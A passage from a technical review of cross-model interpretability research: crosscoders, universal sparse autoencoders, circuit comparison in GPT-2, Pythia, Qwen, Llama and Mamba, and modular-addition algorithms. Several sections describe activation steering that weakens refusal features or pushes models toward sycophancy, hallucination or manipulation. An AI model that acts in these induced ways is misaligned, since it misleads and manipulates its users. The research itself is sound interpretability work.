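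The artificial data were easier than real activations in one respect, because every concept had a single direction in each model that contained it. In real models, a concept may have one direction in one model and be spread over several in the other. The number of features reserved for each model is set before training. In the main experiments, it was 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 features, or about 6,550. This number is the same however much the models differ, so it does not measure the difference between them.

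### Political features in Llama and Qwen

To compare Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats. Claude Opus 4.1 described each feature based on the texts that activated it most and flagged descriptions that might matter for safety. The researchers then used selected features to steer the models.

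One feature exclusive to Qwen was active on text about dissent and human rights in China. Jiralerspong and Bricken call it the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment feature. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce text resembling government propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. With the Hong Kong feature strengthened, Qwen answered "What's on your mind?" by professing loyalty to "one country, two systems".

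Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned balanced answers about the United States into claims of superiority. The feature was specific to the United States, since Llama began praising America even when asked to describe Italy or India, though this required strengthening the feature much more.

In a test of the main feature from each model, Claude rated answers to 30 questions. Steering with a feature changed the ratings in the expected direction in its own model while the text stayed coherent, but had almost no effect in the other model.

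Whether a crosscoder finds these features depends on the size of the partition and on the random start:

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% per model | DFC, 3% per model | DFC, 5% per model (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | not found | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending | not found | not found | found | 2 of 3 |
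| Hong Kong | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |

The standard crosscoder's version of the CCP feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so someone checking the top thousand would have missed it. The comparison favours the DFC but includes only one run of the standard crosscoder. The DFC's results varied from run to run, so one run is not enough to show that a standard crosscoder would usually miss the other features.

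### An unexpected feature in GPT-OSS

Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences between Llama and Qwen. In their second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, they found a feature they had not anticipated, which was exclusive to GPT-OSS and controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. Weakening it led the model to attempt song lyrics and passages from books, but the model usually made them up, which suggests that the feature controls refusal rather than the ability to recall the text.

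Another GPT-OSS feature made the model identify itself as ChatGPT. A CCP alignment feature appeared again in the DeepSeek model. This replication is weaker than it seems, because DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen3 base. All four models in the two comparisons are Transformers, so the study doesn't show how well a crosscoder would work between a Transformer and Mamba.

### Carrying a direction from one model to the other

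If the shared features really correspond, they should be able to translate a direction that the crosscoder never learned. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a "sycophantic" direction in Llama, which they had found with a separate method that uses no dictionary. They picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the same features' Qwen directions:

$$v^B=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(d_i^A,v^A).$$

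Steering Qwen with the result, rescaled to the original length, produced the same kind of flattery and excessive agreement as in Llama. No single feature could have accounted for this, since the closest in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.38. A "hallucinating" direction made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. An "evil" direction carried over less exactly, making Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative.

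These transfers are the study's best evidence that the shared features have similar meanings in both models. However, this evidence comes from example answers, and a comparison with ten randomly chosen shared features would show how much of the effect depends on which features are chosen.

### Testing exclusivity from outside the dictionary

To check the exclusive features, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a test that did not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a stitching map between the two models and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then steered the first model with the original and the second with the translation, at 11 strengths, on open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is

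$$6-\text{similarity}.$$

One Llama feature made Llama generate text about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The similarity was 1, so the feature had the maximum exclusivity score of 5. A feature that made both models focus on the word "problem" had an exclusivity score of 1.

Among features that produced a clear effect in their own model, those in the DFC's exclusive partitions received a score of 5 more often than a standard crosscoder's 500 most one-sided features for each model. Shared features scored almost the same under both designs. All the main political features, and those from GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, received the maximum score.

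But a random sample of other features with the maximum score included features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. Both models probably represent all of these ordinary subjects, so the translation between them may be inaccurate. A stitching map learns to reproduce activations as a whole, so it can get the direction of a rare feature wrong without adding much to its total error. A bad translation could explain Qwen's repetitive text in the floating-islands example just as easily as a missing feature could.

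The exclusive partitions also contained many near-duplicates. Both models had "exclusive" features for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety measures, although both refused similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. Decoupling would produce the same pattern by listing one shared concept separately for each model. Latent scaling can't directly distinguish between these explanations, because it uses one model's direction to explain the other's activations, and Llama and Qwen have different axes. Testing whether a probe can detect Llama's hacking feature in Qwen's activations could help.

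Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive feature is a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other model. So Llama may represent the Chinese government's positions well even without Qwen's feature. They also acknowledge that most exclusive features don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend using the method to find candidates for further testing.

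### Universal sparse autoencoders

A crosscoder sees both models' activations when it decides which features are active. A universal sparse autoencoder has to decide from one model's activations alone. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. At each training step, they pick a model $i$ at random, encode its activations $A^{(i)}$ with that model's encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$, and reconstruct the activations of all three models from the result:

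$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\|A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\|_F,$$

where $D^{(j)}$ holds the features' directions in model $j$. On images left out of training, features encoded from one model explained part of the variation in each of the others, though less than in the model they came from.

Thasarathan and colleagues measured how evenly each of the 6,144 features was used. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's activity that comes from model $i$, its firing entropy is

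$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i.$$

A feature that is active equally often in all three models scores 1, and over 1,000 features scored at or near 1. Another group was centred on about 0.6. A feature that is active equally often in two models and never in the third scores 0.63, so many features in this group are probably active mainly in two of the models.

Models can use a feature equally but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often all three models activated a feature on the same image patch. This happened in 34% of the cases where SigLIP activated a feature, 33% for ViT and 27% for DINOv2. Agreement was higher, at 50% to 80%, for roughly the hundred features that contributed most to reconstruction. They also report a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's number of joint activations and its importance for reconstruction. Part of this correlation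 is automatic, because a feature that is active more often has more chances to be jointly active and also contributes more to the average reconstruction.

Few features were found in only one model. Those unique to DINOv2 included lines converging towards a vanishing point and the tilt of a scene. Thasarathan and colleagues link these features to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistency across different views of an image.

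### Does a shared dictionary find common features or impose them?

Thasarathan and colleagues compared their dictionary with separate SAEs for each model. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match and found matches for only 38% of the universal features in ViT's SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. They conclude that joint training may discover features that separate training misses. The comparison needs a baseline, though, because two SAEs trained on the same model can also differ. Paulo and Belrose trained such a pair and found that they shared only 42% of their features, under a stricter definition of a match. Much of the mismatch could therefore have causes other than joint training.

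Joint training also changes which features a dictionary contains. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that it favors concepts that all the models represent well, because these reduce the total error most. A high proportion of shared features is therefore partly a result of the training objective.

A crosscoder can label a feature as shared when only one model has it. Suppose model A represents legal contracts, while model B represents formal English but doesn't distinguish contracts from other formal writing. The crosscoder can detect contracts from A's activations alone. To reconstruct B's activations on those contracts, it uses B's direction for formal English, since that is what they have in common. Both directions may be long, so the relative norm may be close to 0.5, and the feature will look shared. A universal sparse autoencoder is more likely to expose the problem. When it encodes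 B's activations, the feature should also be active on other formal text, so it will often be active for only one of the two models. The low rates of joint activation among the image models may partly reflect such loose matches.

The categories in a shared dictionary thus depend on both the models and how the dictionary is trained. The sycophantic direction transferred successfully, which would be hard to explain if the shared features had unrelated meanings in the two models. The CCP feature appeared in every run, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training. But researchers choose how many features to reserve for each model, and the objective determines how readily similar features merge. Training a DFC on two models that differ only in their random initialization would show how many exclusive features to expect even when the architecture and data are the same.

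### Finding differences without a dictionary

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, avoid these choices by comparing how two models group the same inputs. Their method, RDX, needs no training. To find what model A groups together and model B does not, it takes these steps:

1. For each input $i$, rank all the other inputs by their distance from it in each model. $D_A^{ij}$ is the rank of input $j$ in model A.
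2. Compare the ranks, giving more weight to inputs that at least one model places close together:

$$G_{ij}=\tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{D_A^{ij}-D_B^{ij}}{\min(D_A^{ij},D_B^{ij})}\right).$$

3. Cluster the inputs so that pairs with strongly negative values of $G$ tend to fall into the same cluster.
4. Show a small grid of images from each cluster.

Suppose one image is another's nearest neighbour in A but only its 101st nearest in B. With $\gamma=0.1$, $G$ is almost exactly −1. If the ranks are 500 and 600 instead, they also differ by 100, but $G$ is only −0.02 because the images are not similar in either model.

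Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on two training stages of a small network that recognises the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8. The network was 94% accurate at the earlier stage and 98% at the later one. Non-negative matrix factorization, an older dictionary method, produced almost identical sets of example images for both stages. This method shows the images that activate each concept most strongly, which tend to be clear examples that both stages handle well. SAEs and clustering each stage separately also failed to reveal the difference, but RDX found groups of digits that the earlier stage placed close together and the later one separated.

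They also score each method by how often two images in the same grid are closer in A than in B. RDX selects images in almost the same way, so a high score on this measure is weak evidence in its favour. The digit experiment is more convincing, although it compares two stages of one network rather than two architectures.

Some differences that RDX finds may disappear if one stretches or mixes one model's activations. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore offer an optional first step that fits a linear transformation to make the two models as similar as possible under CKA. The differences that remain are less likely to come only from scale or choice of axes. But RDX produces groups of images, not directions in activation space, so researchers can't use its results to steer a model and check whether a difference affects the output.

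## Deciding whether two circuits are the same

Suppose a researcher finds two attention heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that link adjectives to the nouns they describe. Trott asks what such a finding could mean for other models. If it generalises, it must be about some property that circuits in different models can share. The head numbers can't be that property because they are arbitrary. Even if Pythia-14M were retrained from a different random start, other heads could end up linking adjectives to nouns.

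### Five axes of correspondence

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since no two brains are identical. They compare cells in different brains by their gene expression, anatomy and firing patterns. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five "axes of correspondence" for circuits:

| Axis | Question | Example of a match |
|---|---|---|
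| Functional | Do the parts do the same job? | Removing them damages the same behaviour in both models |
| Developmental | Do they appear at the same point in training? | Both appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Are they in the same place? | Both are halfway through the layers |
| Relational | Do they connect to other parts in the same way? | Both take input from a head that marks the previous token |
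| Configurational | Do they have the same geometry? | Their weights lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary, but a match on the others makes it more plausible that two circuits are the same. Induction circuits match fairly well on the first four axes, and Trott knows of no study of the fifth. The configurational axis is also hard to apply across architectures, because a Transformer and a Mamba model have different kinds of weights.

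To try out the developmental and positional axes, Trott looked for previous-token heads, one of the simplest kinds of head, in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. There were nine training runs of each size. Each head's score is the average attention it gives to the token just before the current one:

$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens. A head that gives the previous token 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention at three positions scores 0.8.

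In all four sizes, high-scoring heads appeared around step 1,000 of training, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott plotted each run's highest score over training and correlated the curves. The average correlation was 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads had higher scores. The heads' location was less predictable. In Pythia-14M the strongest head was usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run, and across sizes the strongest heads tended only somewhat towards the middle layers.

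The correlations probably make the agreement in timing look closer than it is. Most of the 16 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when scores were mostly still low, and any two curves that stay low and then rise will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend. Without an intervention, the study cannot show whether the models use these heads in the same way, so it does not test the functional axis.

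### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia

Researchers have tested function more directly on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small does this. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

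A simple algorithm solves the task: find all the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. To see whether GPT-2 does something similar, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but took one head's activations from a sentence with three unrelated names. They let this change reach only one chosen destination, such as the output or a particular later head, and measured how much the logit difference fell. Starting from the output and working backwards, they found 26 heads of seven types:

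| Type of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Signals that "John" has already appeared |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Also detects the repeated "John", using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
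| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" only if the regular name movers are missing |

The backup heads complicate any comparison between models. If two models both normally use name movers but only one has good backups, ablating the name movers may have a small effect in that model and a large effect in the other. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. GPT-2 could still do the task when the researchers removed any single MLP after the first, but not when they removed all of them.

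In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same types of head in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Path patching is slow, so they found circuits at each training checkpoint with a faster method, EAP-IG. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each connection carried activations from a corrupted sentence. They then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

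Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as each model learned the task or just before. As training continued, the heads that did a given job sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, although larger models had larger circuits. On Trott's axes, the IOI circuits match in function, roughly in timing and partly in how the heads connect, but differ in which heads they use and how many.

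Two heads can have the "same function" in the sense that they behave alike or that they affect a task in the same way. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a repeated word that the model already expects, can match in the first sense but not the second. GPT-2's negative name movers, which are heads of this type, lower the score of the correct name and so hurt performance. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia, copy suppression heads lower the score of the wrong name, which occurs more often in the sentence, and so help. Ablating the heads would therefore have opposite effects on performance in the two models.

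### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

GPT-2 and Pythia have similar designs, and the Pythia models were all trained on the same data. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from three developers on questions such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:". All six answered at least 98% correctly.

For each question with the answer "Yes", the researchers made a corrupted version by swapping the numbers. They ran the model on the corrupted question, replaced one head's output with its output on the original, and computed

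$$\frac{z_{\text{patched}}-z_{\text{corrupt}}}{z_{\text{clean}}-z_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $z$ measures how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No". If $z$ is 4 on the original question, −4 on the corrupted one and −1 after the replacement, the head scores 3/8, or about 0.38. It has restored over a third of the difference by itself.

They also plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation to see whether "Yes" and "No" questions formed separate groups. Each relative depth below is the head's layer number divided by the number of layers in its model.

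| Model | Highest-scoring head | Its score | Next score | Relative depth | Groups already separate in the layer's input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.67 | no |
| Qwen3-1.7B | layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.61 | no |
| Qwen3-4B | layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.61 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.64 | no |
| Llama 3 8B | layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.47 | yes |
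| Gemma 2 9B | layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.60 | yes |

In the Qwen models, the groups were mixed together in the input to the best head's layer and separate in that head's output. Adding or subtracting the direction that separates the groups at that head shifted the answer steadily and often reversed it. In Llama and Gemma, the groups were already separate before the best head's layer. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen models compute the comparison in one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma compute it earlier and spread it over many parts.

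The evidence for Gemma fits this conclusion, but the evidence for Llama is mixed. Llama's best head scored more than twice as high as its next best, a wider gap than in Qwen2.5-7B, so by this measure its computation is at least as concentrated. The earlier separation distinguishes Llama, but the plots are weak evidence for this difference because they show only the two directions with the most variation. The Qwen layers' inputs may already contain the answer in another direction, which a probe could have checked. Llama and Gemma were also the two largest models, so the study can't fully separate the effect of family from that of size.

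Agreement among the four Qwen models is also uneven, and is clearer on relative depth than on how their heads connect. In Qwen2.5-3B, one earlier head feeds both of the top heads. One top head mainly supports a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other a neuron that promotes "No". Qwen3-1.7B has a similar fork, although its heads separate these roles less cleanly. Bhardia and colleagues report the fork in all four models, but the strongest connections they list for the other two score only 0.06 and 0.02, compared with 0.15 and 0.40 in the first two.

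### An induction circuit without attention heads

Mamba can match a Transformer's circuit only in what its parts do and how they are arranged. In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues matched features between Pythia and Mamba. They also traced how Mamba predicts "Potter" after the second "Harry" in a text that begins "Harry Potter smiled".

To find out when the information enters the running state of layer 17, where a swap had done the most damage, they swapped the layer's inputs to the state one token at a time. Only the swap at "smiled" had a large effect. That input is the local convolution's blend of "smiled" with the three tokens before it. Swapping either the "Harry" or the "Potter" part of the blend also changed the prediction substantially. So the convolution combines the two words at "smiled" and writes the pair into the state, and the model retrieves it at the second "Harry".

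A Transformer also joins "Harry" to "Potter" and later looks the pair up, which is why Wang and colleagues say that both models implement the same algorithm. But the Transformer uses two attention heads in different layers, while Mamba relies mostly on the convolution and state of a single layer. The Transformer also joins the words at "Potter", while Mamba joins them one token later. The architecture doesn't require this delay, because the convolution already has access to both words at "Potter". Wang and colleagues, who call the pattern "off by one", also saw it in an early look at IOI and could not explain it.

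The two circuits are the same when described as "join the words, then look up the pair", but the delay makes them different at the level of individual tokens. This difference can be tested, since swapping activations at "smiled" should disrupt induction in Mamba but hardly affect it in a Transformer. Wang and colleagues compared the circuits only in words, without measuring their similarity numerically, and they traced the circuit in one Mamba model. Newer versions may work differently. Mamba-3 has no short convolution, so it would have to join the words in some other way.

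### Circuits made of shared features

If two models have a common dictionary of features, researchers can describe circuits in both with the same units. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, ICML 2026) does this for pairs of large vision models. It builds on the cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of several later ones. The paper's version, Universal Circuits, spans two models as well as many layers.

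For each image class, such as "rabbit", they prune each model's features down to those that matter for recognising it. They then keep only the features that survive in both models, typically a few hundred per pair. With these alone, both models reach 89% to 98% of the accuracy of their full circuits. Hundreds of other features in the common dictionary survive pruning in only one model. The models can therefore represent the same concept but differ in whether they rely on it for a given class.

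As with crosscoders, training a common dictionary may favour features that fit both models, so some of the agreement may come from the method. The percentages are also relative to the full circuits, not the original models. A transfer experiment by Thasarathan and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They moved a class from one model to another without training the second model further, which would be hard if the shared features played unrelated roles in the two models.

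### One task can have several mechanisms

All these comparisons assume that each model has one circuit for the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness,

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference for the circuit $C$, for the full model $G$, or for the model with every circuit component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

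They first deliberately mixed addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, so the tasks need different circuits. Yet a circuit found on an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 55% appeared only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit and 28% in both. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

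They then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within one task, for example by using three people instead of two in IOI. For each pair of variants, they found a circuit for each and tested it on the other. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
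|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences (induction) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms within one task. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other plus extra parts. Some failures were large, however. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

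Induction transferred in every case, which fits its good record across models. IOI did much worse. In GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues found the original circuit, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred in both directions. Researchers who find different IOI circuits in two models therefore need to check that they used the same kinds of sentences in both. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. This separated the variants well in the seven clearest cases, but in the others it was not consistently better than dividing the examples at random.

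### Consistency and specificity

A circuit could also recur across models because almost any task would produce it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined this in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using six tasks that ranged from addition and IOI to school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits.

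They define a circuit as consistent if it covers most of each example's own circuit. To measure specificity, they ablate circuits and compare the damage. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other five circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is only 5 points. Li and Subramani used two methods of finding circuits, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), and two sizes of unit:

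| Units | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are stable across examples but not very specific to the task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Circuits made of neurons are far more task-specific, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. In a test on one Gemma model, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, so they did not solve the problem.

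These results weaken some earlier evidence of shared mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares about 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The overlap may mean that the two circuits use a common algorithm, or only that both tasks need the same general-purpose parts. The same doubt applies when two models have similar heads, so the circuit for an unrelated task in each model is a useful control.

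The choice of method affects the circuit even more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the Jaccard similarity of their sets of units. The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while those that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. If one research group studied Llama with EAP-IG and another studied Qwen with RelP, their circuits could look very different even if the models worked in the same way.

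### Different connections, same computation

Low overlap can also arise when the model, task and method are all the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They built four datasets from words of different frequency ranges, from rare to very common, and a fifth that mixed them. They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes a connection if corrupting it barely changes the output. Three samples of each kind of dataset and five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

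In all five models, circuits for words in the same frequency range overlapped only slightly more than circuits for words in different ranges. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the overlap was 0.385 within a range and 0.366 between ranges. Two circuits with an overlap of 0.385 share only about 56% of their connections if they are the same size, even though they came from the same model, task and kind of word. A researcher who hadn't measured the overlap within a range might take an overlap of 0.37 between ranges as evidence of different mechanisms for rare and common words.

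Several tests showed that the differing connections did not do different work:

- The researchers took the connections common to all five kinds of dataset and added those found with only one kind. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that kind of word and by 73.3 points on the others.
- Connections found with at least three of the five kinds of dataset were enough to recover at least 99% of the lost accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.
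- In those same models, swapping internal activations between rare-word and common-word inputs made the output follow the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as swaps within one range.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the pattern "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small Transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In these models, the tests did find differences in both structure and function.

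Transfer between whole circuits was less symmetric. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better.

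Circuits that overlap more are not always more interchangeable, either. The pairs of variants for which Rai and colleagues found no transfer had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the 0.37 between Pythia-1.4B's largely interchangeable circuits. The two studies used different models and kept different numbers of connections, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but no single cut-off on overlap would classify both cases correctly.

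The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the algorithm removed. For the connections shared by all of Pythia-1.4B's circuits, this method gave accuracy 85 percentage points higher than keeping those connections alone. A circuit tested this way can therefore seem complete when most of its performance comes from connections outside it.

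## Modular addition: one task, disputed mechanisms

Researchers who compare circuits in language models usually have only a partial account of each model. Modular addition is simple enough to avoid this problem. Adding two numbers modulo 59 means subtracting 59 from their sum if it is 59 or more, so 5 + 7 and 30 + 41 both give 12. With numbers from 0 to 58, there are only 3,481 possible questions, and a short formula describes most neurons in a network that has learned to answer them. Researchers still disagree about whether different networks do the task in the same way, largely because they describe the networks at different levels.

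### Numbers on a circle

Networks trained on this task often place the numbers around a circle. The embedding of a number $a$ then contains the coordinates

$$E_a=\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi ka}{59},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi ka}{59}\big),$$

where the frequency $k$ is a whole number. At frequency 1, the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock. At frequency 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. Most networks use several circles with different frequencies.

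This circular arrangement has exceptions, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity across studies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found the arrangement in only 34% of the one-layer Transformers they trained. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves. The main dispute is about the networks that do arrange the numbers in a circle.

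### Adding angles or adding vectors

Neel Nanda and colleagues had reported that a small Transformer does the task by adding angles. People do the same when they read a clock and work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers, the network computes

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

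These are the coordinates of the answer's own point on the circle. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(c)=\cos\tfrac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59},$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained a Transformer with constant attention, and it still learned the task. They concluded that it used another method, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

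The Pizza algorithm adds the two vectors instead of the angles:

$$E_a+E_b=2\cos\tfrac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{\pi k(a+b)}{59},\ \sin\tfrac{\pi k(a+b)}{59}\big).$$

All pairs with the same answer give vectors on one line through the centre. At frequency 1, for example, the vectors for 5 + 7 and 30 + 41 point in opposite directions. The 59 lines divide the disc into slices, which explains the name.

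The line is at half the answer's angle, so the network still has to double that angle. It can do so approximately with absolute values, because

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t,$$

and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(c)=\big|\cos\tfrac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\big|\,\cos\tfrac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}.$$

This differs from the Clock's score only in the first factor, which comes from the length of the summed vector. At frequency 1, two questions give these results:

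| Question | Answer | Clock vector | Length | Pizza vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7 | 12 | (0.29, 0.96) | 1 | (1.60, 1.19) | 1.99 |
| 5 + 34 | 39 | (−0.53, −0.85) | 1 | (−0.03, 0.05) | 0.05 |

Zhong and colleagues average the two vectors, which halves the Pizza lengths. The numbers 5 and 34 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their vectors nearly cancel and a little noise could change the Pizza's answer, a weakness the Clock doesn't have.

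A Pizza network can make up for this with other circles. The one that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 17, 3 and 44, at which the summed vector for 5 and 34 has lengths of 0.87, 0.16 and 0.78. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with all three. It also had three companion circles at double those frequencies, and with all six its accuracy was 100%. Doubling the frequency puts numbers from opposite sides of a circle next to each other. At frequency 2, for example, 5 is at position 10 and 34 is at position 9.

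### Two ways to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues proposed two metrics. The first, distance irrelevance, tests whether the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. If $L(a,b)$ is that score, then

$$q=\frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \mathrm{std}\{L(a,b): b-a=d\}}{\mathrm{std}\{L(a,b): \text{all } a,b\}}.$$

In a Pizza network, pairs with the same difference have similar scores, so $q$ is low. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary Transformer.

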